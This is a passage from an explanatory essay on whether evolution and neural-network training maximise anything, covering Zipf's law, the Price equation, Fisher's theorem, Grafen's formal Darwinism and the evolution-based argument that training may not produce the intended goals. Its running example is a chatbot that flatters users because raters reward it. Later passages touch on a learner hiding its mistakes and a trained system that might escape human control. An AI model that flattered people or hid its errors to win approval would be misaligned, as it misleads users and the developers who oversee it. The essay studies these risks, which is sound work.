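3. If we rank words by frequency, the one-letter words come first, then the two-letter words, and so on. Moving from one length to the next multiplies the rank by about 26 and divides the frequency by 32.5.
4. Frequency is therefore roughly proportional to 1 ÷ rank^1.07, since 26^1.07 is about 32.5.

Random typing produces meaningless text that saves nobody any effort, yet its word frequencies follow a power law with an exponent very close to that of Zipf's law, which is about 1. Its short words are also the most common, which might otherwise look like clear evidence of economy.

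The derivation is less exact than it looks, because it tracks only the average trend from one word length to the next. If all letters are equally likely, the 26 one-letter words are equally common, and so are the 676 two-letter words, so the graph falls in steps. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010), in *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*, compared ten English works, including *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, with random texts of the same length in words, measuring the number of different words, the average rank and the spread of the ranks. In every comparison the real text differed from the average random text by at least 36.8 standard deviations. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,300 times, whatever the shape of the distribution. Random texts that used the book's own letter frequencies also failed to match it.

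This is strong evidence against random typing with the settings they tried, but it is not evidence for least effort, which they did not test. With texts this long, even a fairly good model might fail. Zipf's formula is itself an approximation, and researchers disagree on its exact form. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* tested three versions of it on 31,075 texts. Holme thinks economy affects language, since common words tend to be shorter, but that this tendency is too weak to produce such a regular law unless some blind statistical process also smooths the result.

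### Four kinds of explanation

These accounts of Zipf's law are different kinds of explanation:

- An explanation by mechanism describes the working parts. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg, for example, point out that writers take nearly finished words from a mental store and do not assemble them letter by letter.
- An explanation by history traces how earlier events led to the present state. In Simon's model, a word is common now because early uses led to further uses.
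- An explanation by statistics shows that a pattern will appear when many events combine, almost whatever the events are. Random typing was an attempt at this.
- An explanation by optimum shows that the result is the best available under stated constraints, as Zipf and Mandelbrot tried to do.

Tinbergen's four questions about behaviour include those of mechanism, history and function, and an optimum can help answer the last. They do not cover statistical explanations, which are easy to overlook when a pattern seems to need a purpose to explain it.

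Several explanations can hold at once, as with the flattering chatbot. Something inside a male dung fly ends the mating, selection among his ancestors probably shaped that mechanism, and the resulting duration is close to the best. Explanations compete only where they imply different facts. For example, telegraph companies charged by the word, so if least effort shapes word frequencies, telegrams should have a different distribution from letters on the same subjects. Random typing gives no reason to expect such a difference.

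A decision can be explained without showing that it was optimal. Holme describes agreeing to mentor a young academic, partly from habit and partly because he was not too busy when the request came. Someone looking for an optimum could answer that he was following a norm which evolved to keep people's commitments in balance. But that is a claim about how the norm arose over many years. It needs its own evidence, and it does not improve the explanation of his decision that day.

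### The thrown ball

Physics has a striking example of an optimum that nobody seeks. Throw a ball straight up so that it returns to your hand after two seconds. For any imaginable path, physicists can calculate a quantity called the action. At each moment they subtract the energy the ball has because of its height from the energy it has because of its motion, and they add up the results over the whole flight. Consider paths that rise and fall smoothly to a peak of h metres. For a ball of one kilogram, taking gravity as 10 metres per second per second, the action is:

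4/3 × (h² − 10h)

Peaks of 4 and 6 metres both give −32, while a peak of 5 metres gives the minimum, −33.3. The real ball rises 5 metres. This is an instance of the principle of least action.

The ball's path can also be calculated with Newton's laws, from the force on the ball at each moment. Holme notes that the two formulations are equivalent, so saying that the path has the least action is another way of stating the laws of motion. The ball did not compare possible flights, as the least-action description seems to suggest, or try any other path. There was also no population of balls from which wasteful ones disappeared. The real path does not always have the least action. If we follow a weight bobbing on a spring for more than half a cycle, some neighbouring paths have a smaller action. The general principle is only that very small changes to the path leave the action almost unchanged.

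An extremum in the equations therefore does not show that anything was selected or sought. To show that, one has to find the process responsible, such as differences in reproduction, learning from results, or a search through options.

### When an optimum adds a prediction

Behaviour does not have to be an optimisation to be explained. A mechanism, a history or a statistical argument can explain it. Sometimes the optimum is only a restatement, as it is with the ball. Holme's rule seems right to us: anyone who explains something as an optimisation has to show that optimisation is taking place.

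Where optimisation is taking place, the optimum can help us predict things that we could not predict from the mechanism alone. Suppose cattle become scarce, and a male dung fly now needs 300 minutes between matings for searching and guarding. If nothing else changes, the best mating duration rises from 42 to about 51 minutes. A biologist who completely understood the fly's internal timing could predict what today's males would do on the new pasture, and they might well still stop after 36 minutes. But the biologist could not predict from the timing mechanism alone how it would change over many generations. The optimum suggests that matings will become longer, provided that males differ heritably in their timing and nothing else prevents the change. The change could be slow, because a male who still stopped after 36 minutes would be only about 3% less successful than one who mated for the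 best duration.

Optima are also useful for predicting a system whose mechanism is too complicated to follow, such as the chess program. But the prediction's reliability depends on how well some process pushes the system towards the optimum. If the company with the flattering chatbot told its raters to penalise flattery and kept training, an optimality model could suggest how the chatbot would eventually behave, given what the raters reward and which answers it can produce. Without further training, the new instructions would not change the chatbot, and we could predict its behaviour only from its existing mechanism.

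## Does natural selection maximise anything?

The dung fly calculation relied on the assumption that selection pushes mating times towards the best available. Biologists who study behaviour often assume more generally that natural selection maximises fitness, the expected number of copies or descendants that a variant leaves. Most biologists who study the mathematics of heredity doubt this. This matters for the population claim because a forecast that AI systems will become whatever leaves the most copies relies on a similar assumption.

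### The Price equation

The Price equation, named after George Price, splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to change between parent and offspring. Kenneth Harris derives it in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, and the steps are short:

1. Each variant makes up a share x of the population, has fitness f and scores z on some trait. The average score is z̄ = Σ xz.
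2. Selection multiplies each share by the variant's fitness relative to the average, f/f̄. A variant twice as fit as the average doubles its share.
3. The offspring of a variant may differ from it. If they score z′ on average, the new population average is Σ x(f/f̄)z′.
4. Subtracting the old average and rearranging gives:

Δz̄ = Σ x(f/f̄ − 1)z + Σ x(f/f̄)(z′ − z)

The sum containing (f/f̄ − 1) is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait, which is positive when fitter variants tend to score higher. So the equation is usually written:

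Δz̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ x(f/f̄)(z′ − z)

Suppose a company runs a blunt chatbot and a flattering one in equal numbers. Each blunt copy leaves one successor and each flattering copy leaves three. The company also retrains every successor to flatter less, which lowers its flattery score by 0.15.

| | Blunt | Flattering | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| Fitness | 1 | 3 | 2 |
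| Flattery score | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Share after selection | 0.25 | 0.75 | |
| Average score if successors were exact copies | | | 0.50 |
| Score after retraining | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Selection raises average flattery by 0.10 and retraining lowers it by 0.15, so the average falls by 0.05 even though the flattering chatbot left three times as many successors. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that users prefer bluntness.

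Selection also uses up the variation it depends on. If the company stopped retraining and the two fitnesses stayed the same, selection would raise the average by 0.06 in the next generation and by less than 0.03 in the one after, because nearly all the chatbots would by then be flattering. The company could retrain again at any time, so directed variation can outweigh selection for as long as someone keeps directing it.

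The Price equation holds for any population and any trait, so it predicts nothing until someone has measured the fitnesses and the effect of retraining.

### Fisher's theorem

The trait in the Price equation can be fitness itself. The covariance between relative fitness and fitness is the variance in fitness divided by its mean. If offspring are exactly like their parents, nothing else remains:

Δf̄ = Var(f) ÷ f̄

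A variance can't be negative, so average fitness never falls. This is a simple version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In the chatbot example without retraining, fitness has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, so average fitness rises by 0.5, to 2.5. It then rises to 2.8 and approaches 3. It can't exceed 3, because selection alone changes only the proportions of existing variants.

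The result fails once offspring can differ from their parents. Suppose copying errors make 40% of the flattering chatbot's successors blunt, while blunt chatbots always copy correctly. After selection, three quarters of the successors have flattering parents, and 40% of these lose 2 units of fitness, which lowers average fitness by 0.6. Selection adds only 0.5, so average fitness falls from 2 to 1.9. It keeps falling towards 1.8, where the two effects cancel. Even in a population of only flattering chatbots, average fitness would fall from 3 to 1.8.

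Average fitness can also fall without any mutation when a variant's fitness depends on how common it is. Suppose flattering chatbots always attract more users than blunt ones, but people trust all chatbots less as flattery spreads. Let s be the share of chatbots that flatter, and let fitness be 3 − 2s for blunt chatbots and 4 − 2s for flattering ones. Flattering chatbots always have the higher fitness, so they spread. As s rises from 0 to 1, the population's average fitness, 3 − s, falls from 3 to 2.

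Fisher knew of such cases and constructed one himself. Birch (2016), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, explains how Fisher's theorem can still be true. On an interpretation that Price suggested in 1972, the theorem concerns only the part of the change in average fitness that would occur if each gene kept the same average effect on fitness. The chatbots give a rough parallel. When half of them flatter, the flatterers have a fitness of 3 and the others 2, with a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.25. If those fitnesses stayed fixed, selection would raise the average by 0.1. But as the flattering share rises to 0.6, the loss of trust lowers every chatbot's fitness by 0.2, and the average falls to 2.4.

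One could say that selection pushed fitness up by 0.1 while the environment worsened. *The purpose of adaptation* defends Fisher's theorem in a broadly similar way, as a formal basis for the view that organisms will appear to have the purpose of maximising fitness, even if they do not achieve it. Birch objects that selection itself often changes the average effects of genes, so the part that always increases is not the whole effect of selection. His objection seems decisive in the chatbot case, because selection favoured flattering chatbots and their spread reduced trust.

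### Survival of the flattest

In Harris's account of the standard biological model, a variant's fitness does not depend on how common it is, and mutation can turn one variant into another. The population then usually settles into a stable mix. Which variants dominate depends on how fast a variant and its mutated descendants multiply as a group over many generations.

One can picture the possible variants as points on a map, with height standing for fitness. A variant at the top of a tall, narrow peak reproduces quickly, but many of its offspring land on the low ground around it. Offspring born on a broad hill mostly land on ground almost as high as their parents'. For a population centred on a smooth, bell-shaped peak, Harris gives the long-run growth per generation as:

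λ = h × (2 ÷ (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

Here h is the height of the peak and d is the number of dimensions in which variants can differ. The mutation ratio, ν, is the square of the ratio of typical mutation size to peak width. When ν is 1, a typical mutation is as large as the peak is wide, and when ν is 0.01, it is a tenth of that size.

| Dimensions | Tall, narrow peak (height 10, ν = 1) | Low, broad peak (height 2, ν = 0.01) |
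|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.18 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 2.36 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 1.21 |

In ten dimensions, the population on the tall peak shrinks to about 8% of its size each generation, while the one on the low peak grows by 21%. If mutations rarely carry descendants from one peak to the other, the low-peak population grows about 15-fold relative to the tall-peak population every generation. Biologists call this survival of the flattest. Without mutation, the tall-peak population would instead grow fivefold relative to the low-peak one. Mutations can do harm in more ways when there are more dimensions, because there are more traits to disturb.

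Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, tested the idea on two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus. They let both adapt to the same hamster kidney cells for about 100 generations, then estimated the fitness of 1,000 clones from each by measuring the hole that each clone's descendants made in a layer of cells. Population A contained the fastest growers but also a long tail of poor ones, while population B's clones clustered around intermediate fitness.

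When the two populations competed in equal numbers under normal conditions, A won. Sanjuán and colleagues then added 5-fluorouracil, a chemical that causes mutations. B did steadily better as the dose rose, and won above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. Another mutation-causing chemical also shifted the competition towards B. A always won in simulations that used the clones' measured fitnesses and ignored further mutation, so the clones' initial fitness could not explain the reversal.

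There is strong evidence that B tolerated mutations better than A, though it comes from a single pair of virus populations. Sanjuán and colleagues sequenced parts of both genomes after treatment and found more mutations in B, which is evidence against the explanation that B won by keeping more of the chemical out of its genetic material. In another experiment, they passed 24 lines of each virus through repeated bottlenecks, which let harmful mutations build up. A's lines lost more fitness, and the estimated average loss of fitness from a harmful mutation was about seven times as large in A as in B.

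Sanjuán and colleagues also cite compatible results from viroids, tiny infectious molecules that attack plants, and from simulated organisms. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, the share of lethal mutations fell as simulated networks evolved at a high mutation rate, another sign of the same effect.

The winning variant is still the fitter one if fitness covers later descendants as well as immediate offspring. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* treats robustness to mutation as a component of fitness, alongside speed of replication, so the flattest variant can be the fittest at high mutation rates. In this model, selection therefore favours the variant with the highest long-run growth λ, which can be calculated in advance. But λ depends on the variant's surroundings on the map as well as the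 variant itself, so measuring only how fast the variant reproduces would not reveal it. The calculation also assumes that mutations are small and about as likely to go one way as the other, which Harris considers unsuitable for AI systems that design their successors.

### When everyone shares the same risk

Even with perfect copying, the variant with the most expected offspring can lose. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows why, using a model that Brennan and Lo published in 2011.

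In a hypothetical population, birds nest either by a river or on a hill. In a dry year, every river nest produces two surviving young and every hill nest fails. In a wet year, the reverse happens. Each year has a three-in-four chance of being dry, and the birds can't tell in advance. All members of a lineage inherit the same probability f of nesting by the river, and each bird lives for one year.

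A bird that always chooses the river can expect 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 young, more than with any other behaviour. But the whole lineage dies in the first wet year. The chance of ten years without a wet year is 0.75^10, or about 5.6%. In that case one founder has 1,024 descendants, and otherwise it has none. The expected number of descendants after ten years is therefore about 58, even though the lineage has about a 94% chance of being extinct by then.

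A mixed lineage multiplies by 2f in a dry year and by 2(1 − f) in a wet one. Its typical growth per year over a long period is:

2 × f^0.75 × (1 − f)^0.25

With f = 0.75, for example, a dry year multiplies the lineage by 1.5 and a wet year halves it. Three dry years and one wet year multiply it by 1.5³ × 0.5, or about 1.69, which is equivalent to multiplying it by about 1.14 each year.

| Probability of nesting by the river | Expected young per bird | Long-run growth per year |
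|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| 1.00 | 1.50 | 0, since extinction is certain eventually |

The best value of f is exactly 0.75, the probability of a dry year. Brennan and Lo call this probability matching. It looks irrational in an individual, because nesting on the hill a quarter of the time lowers a bird's chance of success to 62.5%, from the 75% it would have if it always nested by the river. An observer who assumed that birds maximise their expected number of young would count every hill nest as a mistake.

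The result depends on the birds sharing the same weather. If each nest had a dry or wet year independently of the others, a large lineage that always chose the river would multiply by very nearly 1.5 every year, and selection would favour it. The same behaviour can therefore be the best or the worst available, depending on whether the members of a lineage fail in the same years.

Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by choosing the wrong mix its growth regret. If p is the probability of a dry year, it equals:

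p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when f = p. With p = 0.75 and natural logarithms, a lineage with f = 0.70 has a regret of about 0.006 per year and one with f = 0.65 about 0.023, so doubling a small error roughly quadruples the regret. At f = 0.50 the regret is about 0.13, and at f = 1 it is infinite.

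Selection therefore maximises the expected logarithm of a lineage's yearly growth in this model, so here too it maximises something. This quantity differs from the one selection maximises when risks are independent, and an individual that cared only about its own young would want something different from both.

### Grafen's formal Darwinism

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to establish a general connection between selection and maximisation. Grafen's *Formalizing Darwinism and inclusive fitness theory* argues that population geneticists who deny this connection have misunderstood what fitness maximisation means. They usually look for a quantity, such as the population's average fitness, that rises until evolution stops. According to *The formal darwinism project in outline* (Grafen, 2014), biologists instead mean that individual organisms act as if they were trying to maximise their fitness.

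Individuals can each maximise their own fitness, given what the others do, without maximising the population's average fitness. When every chatbot flatters in the example above, each has fitness 2, and a blunt one would have only 1. But if they were all blunt, each would have 3. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, agree with Grafen that maximisation by individuals and maximisation by populations are separate matters.

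Grafen's method is to write down a problem of the kind economists use for rational choice, with a set of possible traits and a quantity to make as large as possible. He then proves links between this problem and a version of the Price equation. As Birch sets them out, the links are:

- If every individual has the best possible trait, there is no scope for selection, and no other trait in the set would be favoured if it appeared.
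- If all individuals fall short by the same amount, there is no scope for selection yet, but a better trait would be favoured if it appeared.
- If individuals differ in how well they do, there is scope for selection, and the change in each gene's frequency equals its covariance with success.
- If there is no scope for selection and no other trait in the set would be favoured, every individual has the best possible trait.

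The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that no gene is favoured in inheritance, that all individuals face the same problem, and that fitness does not depend on how common a trait is. Grafen later extended them to social behaviour using inclusive fitness, which also counts an individual's effects on the reproduction of its relatives.

Birch and Okasha accept the links but deny that these show selection leads to the best traits. Their main example is the sickle-cell gene. People with one copy have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies have a serious blood disease. If, for illustration, people with one copy had fitness 1, people with none had 0.8, and people with two had 0, selection would bring the gene to a stable frequency of one in six. Only about 28% of people at birth would then have the best trait, a single copy.

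Grafen's links remain true here only because of how he defines scope for selection. He counts any logically possible gene, including one that protects against malaria without causing sickle-cell disease. Such a gene would spread, so there is scope for selection even though none of the genes present is changing in frequency.

A population can also have no scope for selection without having settled. If everyone alive had exactly one copy, everyone would have the best trait and, by Grafen's definition, there would be no scope for selection. But with random mating, a quarter of the next generation would have no copy and a quarter would have two, and average fitness would fall from 1 to 0.7. Birch concludes that the absence of scope for selection is neither necessary nor sufficient for a population to have settled.

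Okasha and Paternotte add that the links would hold even if such genetic obstacles were everywhere and organisms were seldom close to optimal. The success of research that assumes fitness maximisation may justify the assumption, but then the evidence comes from that research, not from Grafen's proofs. Okasha and Paternotte report that Grafen calls cases like the sickle-cell gene exceptional, and say they do not see on what basis.

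Selection may also never reach a stable state. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, each type spreads when the type it beats is common, and then gives way to the type that beats it. Genes associated with success increase at every step, as Grafen's links require, but the population keeps cycling through the same types. In *Formal Darwinism*, Sarkar thinks it implausible that anything close to fitness is maximised when fitness depends on how common a trait is.

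In his response to commentaries on the 2014 paper, Grafen rejected all claims of substantive technical error. Most of what Birch and Okasha say is compatible with this, since they object to what the proofs are taken to establish. The two sides have since moved closer. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) adopt a compromise that Birch proposed. They accept that nobody has shown that inclusive fitness is maximised in a fully general model, but keep the idea as a way of organising research. In *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, Levin and Grafen (2021) returned to models in which others had looked for such maximisation without finding it. They report that it does occur if individuals mix their behaviours at random in certain proportions.

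### Maximisation under stated conditions

Some biologists hope that genetic obstacles are temporary. Birch describes Peter Hammerstein's comparison of an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several stops before its last. The sickle-cell population would be at an intermediate stop, and a new mutation that gave protection without the disease would set it moving again. At the last stop, each individual would be doing the best it could given what the others did. But the population gets there only if suitable mutations occur and the environment stays the same long enough, and theory alone can't guarantee either.

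Birch therefore recommends giving up the search for a universal principle and instead asking under what conditions selection leads to the best available trait. If a population behaves optimally, as Orzack and Sober accepted for the New Hampshire wasps, this may be because those conditions held in its past. Biologists can look for independent evidence that they did.

The same approach suits AI systems, though the conditions differ. The sickle-cell problem arises because each parent passes on only half its genes, so it does not affect a chatbot that is copied whole. A chatbot's fitness could easily depend on what other chatbots are like, since users choose between rival products. Shared risk could easily matter too, if a single rule or fault could remove every copy of a model at once. When developers retrain a model, its successor is not a faithful copy, so even Fisher's simple theorem does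 not guarantee that the average fitness of such a population will rise.

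## Is training a neural network a form of natural selection?

The claim that training a single network resembles natural selection has some mathematical support, even though gradient descent changes one network and natural selection changes a population.

### Training by random mutation

Suppose an engineer trains a network without calculating a gradient. She adds a small random number to every weight, drawn separately from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the error has not risen, she keeps the new weights. Otherwise she goes back to the old ones. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that if the mutations are very small, the weights move on average in the direction gradient descent would take. The reasoning is roughly this:

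1. Over a very short distance, the error behaves like an even slope. A mutation raises or lowers it only by moving the weights uphill or downhill, and sideways movement makes no difference.
2. Sideways movements in opposite directions are equally likely, and the engineer's rule treats them alike, so they cancel on average.
3. Half of the mutations go uphill, and she rejects them.
4. The other half go downhill by 0.8σ on average. Since a rejected mutation produces no movement, the average over all attempts is about 0.4σ downhill, or exactly σ ÷ √(2π).

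For example, suppose the error rises by 3 for each unit added to one weight and by 4 for each unit added to another. If σ is 0.01, the average attempt changes the first weight by −0.0024 and the second by −0.0032. Gradient descent would also change them in the ratio 3 to 4.

With this rule, the average step has the same length on a steep slope as on a gentle one, whereas ordinary gradient descent takes longer steps where the slope is steeper. Whitelam and colleagues obtain ordinary gradient descent by letting the engineer keep some harmful mutations. She keeps a mutation that raises the error by ΔU with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β makes her stricter. Every harmful mutation has an equally likely mirror image that helps. If she kept both, they would cancel, but she rejects a fraction of the harmful ones, roughly βΔU. This leaves an average movement downhill that grows with the slope:

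average change in the weights = −(βσ²/2) × gradient

The result was tested on networks learning to reproduce a sine wave. In a network with 90 weights, the average of 1,000 runs of training by mutation closely followed gradient descent, though the largest weights differed somewhat. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, the average of 100 runs was almost identical to the network that gradient descent produced. Larger mutations made the match worse, and it disappeared once they were large enough.

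A company that trains a chatbot gets the result of one run, and a single run wanders much more than the average of many. In the larger network, less than 1% of the length of a typical accepted mutation is in the downhill direction. With a billion weights, the figure would be about one part in 40,000. In a test where the engineer's rule allowed some harmful mutations, individual runs did not closely resemble gradient descent, although their average did.

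Ordinary training is also random, because each step uses a small batch of examples and the direction of the step depends partly on which examples are in the batch. If two weights matter mainly for questions about chess, a batch full of chess questions will move both in a coordinated way, whereas random mutation moves each one independently.

### What the result covers

The engineer's procedure compares one parent with one mutant at a time. To extend the result to a living population, one has to assume that:

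- a genome's fitness never changes, whatever happens to the environment and whichever other genomes are common;
- a genome consists of a fixed number of quantities that vary smoothly, as weights do;
- mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction;
- each mutation spreads to the whole population or disappears before the next one arises;
- individuals do not exchange genes.

In another version, many mutations spread at once, but this requires individuals to mix their genes so thoroughly that the population never splits into species.

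No living population meets all these conditions, but some departures from them matter little. If some mutations are more likely than others, average fitness still tends to rise, though the population's path is skewed towards the likelier mutations. It matters more if the fitness of a trait changes as the population changes. In the earlier example, in which people trusted chatbots less as flattery spread, selection lowered average fitness. Gradient descent on a fixed error function can't raise the error if it uses the exact gradient and small enough steps.

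The shared equation is also weak evidence that training and evolution are the same kind of process. Whitelam and colleagues adapted their proof from work in the 1990s on physical particles. The same sort of equation describes a speck of dust drifting through a thick liquid under a steady force, which isn't natural selection. Training a single network isn't natural selection either, in the sense used here, because it doesn't involve variants that leave different numbers of copies. The two could still be similar enough for us to learn something by comparing them.

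### Differences that affect the outcome

| Natural selection | Training one network | What the difference changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tests random mutations by their overall effect on an individual | Computes a separate adjustment for every weight | Training can correct a small fault without waiting for a lucky mutation |
| Requires a population of variants | Changes one network | Competition between variants, shared risks and chance extinction play no part within a run |
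| Depends on how many offspring each individual leaves | Gives feedback at every step | Training leaves fewer details of behaviour open |
| Shapes a genome, which builds a brain that then learns | Sets the weights that produce the behaviour | Training can act on a preference directly |
| Has nobody in charge | Has developers who test the network and revise the data or reward | Developers can correct the faults they notice |

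Some descriptions of training obscure the first of these differences. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a simple optimiser adjusting a hundred billion numbers "by trial and error". That fits the engineer with her random mutations better than it fits gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust the weights without trying the alternatives. Their main point still holds, because no engineer chooses the individual weights or knows in advance what they will do together.

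The frequency of feedback probably matters more for the argument about AI goals. A person's number of children is very weak evidence of which of their thousands of habits helped. In pretraining, a network gets feedback on every word it predicts. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist argues that evolution left room for strange drives because it selected only for reproductive success, while developers can supply as much detailed supervision as they like.

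But detailed feedback can still be wrong. If raters cannot distinguish tactful honesty from subtle flattery, more of their ratings will not teach a chatbot the difference. Developers can revise the training, but they will only correct flattery that their tests reveal.

### The argument from contraception

Yudkowsky set out the biological half of the argument in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), taking the title phrase from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Human ancestors who liked sugar and fat tended to eat better and leave more children, because calories were scarce. Their descendants inherited the taste and now eat chocolate and ice cream even where calories are plentiful and overeating harms them. Someone whose goal was to spread their genes would not eat a cookie unless they were starving. People therefore carry out adaptations that used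 to help reproduction, whether or not these still do.

Contraception is a more direct example. Sexual desire spread because it led to children, but people can now satisfy it without having them. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the lesson to AI in the fourth chapter of their book. According to AI Frontiers' summary, they use evolution to warn against the intuition that selecting for friendly behaviour will produce friendly AI. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what people pursued and what helped them reproduce became large once new technology gave them more options.

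The argument has three premises, though people often leave the last unstated:

1. Natural selection shaped human beings for reproduction.
2. Human beings do not aim at reproduction as such, as their use of contraception shows.
3. Training an AI system resembles natural selection in the respects that produced this mismatch.

The cautious conclusion is that training a system for a goal need not produce one that wants that goal. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the bolder conclusion that it probably will not in their chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For".

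### Did selection have a target?

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that premise 1, that selection shaped people for reproduction, is a technically incorrect shorthand. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and which traits selection favours depends on the circumstances. Selection might favour thick fur in a cold climate and thin fur in a warm one, whereas a developer training a network to recognise cats can reward the same thing throughout. The Price equation similarly represents a variant's fitness and its score on a trait as separate quantities.

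The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* suggests that selection shaped people to mate, hunt, gather food, find allies and avoid disease. People do want many of these things, so on that description evolution produced more or less what it selected for.

This description is fair, but it is much easier to give after seeing the result. If a chatbot turned out to want approval, someone could say that its training had selected for winning approval, but its developers, who wanted it to be helpful, would have needed to know that beforehand. The objection therefore shows that "what evolution selected for" is ambiguous, and the same ambiguity is a practical problem for anyone who trains an AI system.

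*Genetic fitness* also calls premise 2, that people do not aim at reproduction, misleading at best. Many people want children and go to great trouble to raise them, and the human population has grown enormously since people began to farm. A defender can reply that wanting two children is different from wanting as many surviving descendants as possible. Few men donate sperm as often as clinics will let them, although it would be an easy way to have more children. So the premise holds if it means that people do not try to maximise their reproduction, but it would be wrong to say that human desires no longer have anything to do with reproduction.

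### Pope's objection

The remaining premise, that training resembles natural selection in the relevant respects, has attracted the most criticism. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution involves two nested processes and that AI training has nothing comparable. In the inner process, an animal's brain learns throughout its life, while in the outer process, selection slightly changes the genes that build the next generation's brains. When the animal dies, everything it learned is lost except what others have learned too.

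A human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, at a cautious estimate of two per second, while natural selection takes one step. Pope first used this comparison to argue against a forecast that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities did. People advanced quickly once culture let them pass on what they had learned. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI systems have no similar store of wasted learning to exploit, because developers do not run a billion steps of learning, delete the result and then make one small change to the learning procedure.

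Researchers have tried nested training on a smaller scale. Pope describes one method that used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner process than in the outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner computation.

The objection applies to contraception too. In the usual account, evolution trained humans in one environment and they now behave differently in another, but a person born today has learned from today's world since birth. Pope calls ancestral and modern humans different "training runs", so comparing them is like training two copies of a network on different data and finding that they behave differently, rather than training one network and watching it fail in a new environment.

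A defender could reply that selection trained the genome, and that the genome's environment did change. The genes behind a taste for sugar spread when sugar was scarce, and they still produce the same taste where it is plentiful. This seems right, but the closest parallel in AI would then be a network design or reward system that developers tuned in one setting and used to train new networks in another. The example is weaker evidence about how a network will behave after its training.

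The objection would also be weaker for systems that keep learning for a long time after training. Language models already adapt within a single conversation. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* compares this adaptation with evolution's invention of brains, but lists the comparison among the more tenuous parallels. If developers built systems that learned from their own experience for years, guided by internal signals of success, those systems would have an inner process more like the one Pope describes.

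### Dogs, hens and children

Selective breeding may be a better comparison than natural selection, because a breeder, like a developer, chooses which behaviour to favour and controls the surroundings. If so, premise 3 is weaker, since the human mismatch arose without anyone choosing which behaviour to favour. Breeders have produced dogs that are mostly loyal and friendly to people. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* expects that dogs bred for both intelligence and friendliness would remain roughly friendly even as they became smarter than their owners.

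The pessimist replies with two breeding failures. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of breeding less. When breeders chose the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer. The breeders' rule did not distinguish between a hen that laid more eggs and one that bullied the others into laying fewer. Raters can make a similar mistake when they want helpful answers but tend to choose flattering ones.

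Breeding therefore justifies neither general confidence in training nor general despair about it. The optimist sensibly takes the failures as a reason to think carefully about what one is selecting for, but the breeders presumably did not foresee the bullying. Dogs are also limited evidence about systems more capable than people, because no dog has ever been in a position to escape human control for good, and we do not know whether one would stay loyal if it could.

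Training can also be compared to learning within a lifetime instead of to evolution. A brain, like a network, improves through many small adjustments driven by prediction errors and reward. Pope considers this comparison more informative than the one with evolution, though he says that is a very low bar. How close the comparison is also depends on how much people learn their desires rather than inherit them. Evolutionary psychologists such as Tooby and Cosmides think inherited adaptations play a large part.

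In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman defends the older comparison between training and evolution. Buckman points out that a network is trained first and used afterwards, while people learn as they act, and that pretraining uses an internet's worth of text, far more than any child reads. In these respects, pretraining looks more like the evolution of the human brain than like a person's education.

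Even if childhood is a better comparison than natural selection, the cautious conclusion still holds. A pupil whose teacher praises correct answers may come to love the subject. Another may care only about the praise, and a third may learn to hide mistakes. All three could behave alike in class, so the teacher would need to see them elsewhere to tell them apart. But the comparison doesn't support the bold conclusion, because plenty of pupils come to love the subject.

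### Should analogies give way to experiments?

Some critics would drop analogies altogether. An engineer who wants to know how much weight a bridge can carry can use records of other bridges if she has nothing else, but they add little once she has measured the bridge itself. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* complains that the pessimist promised empirical evidence and then offered evolution, when researchers can study trained networks directly. Pope adds that if we understand what caused human abilities to jump, and that cause is absent from AI training, the human case should not affect our forecasts at all.

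This objection is that the three premises are of little use, even if they are true. Researchers can now train a model with a known reward and observe what it pursues in new situations, which is better evidence about that model than any fact about human evolution. The analogy's past successes do little to weaken this objection. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power* lists several parallels, including that attackers who craft inputs to fool a network usually beat its defenders, as one might expect from how common arms races are in nature. But researchers already knew about these attacks, so the parallel did not test the analogy's ability to predict.

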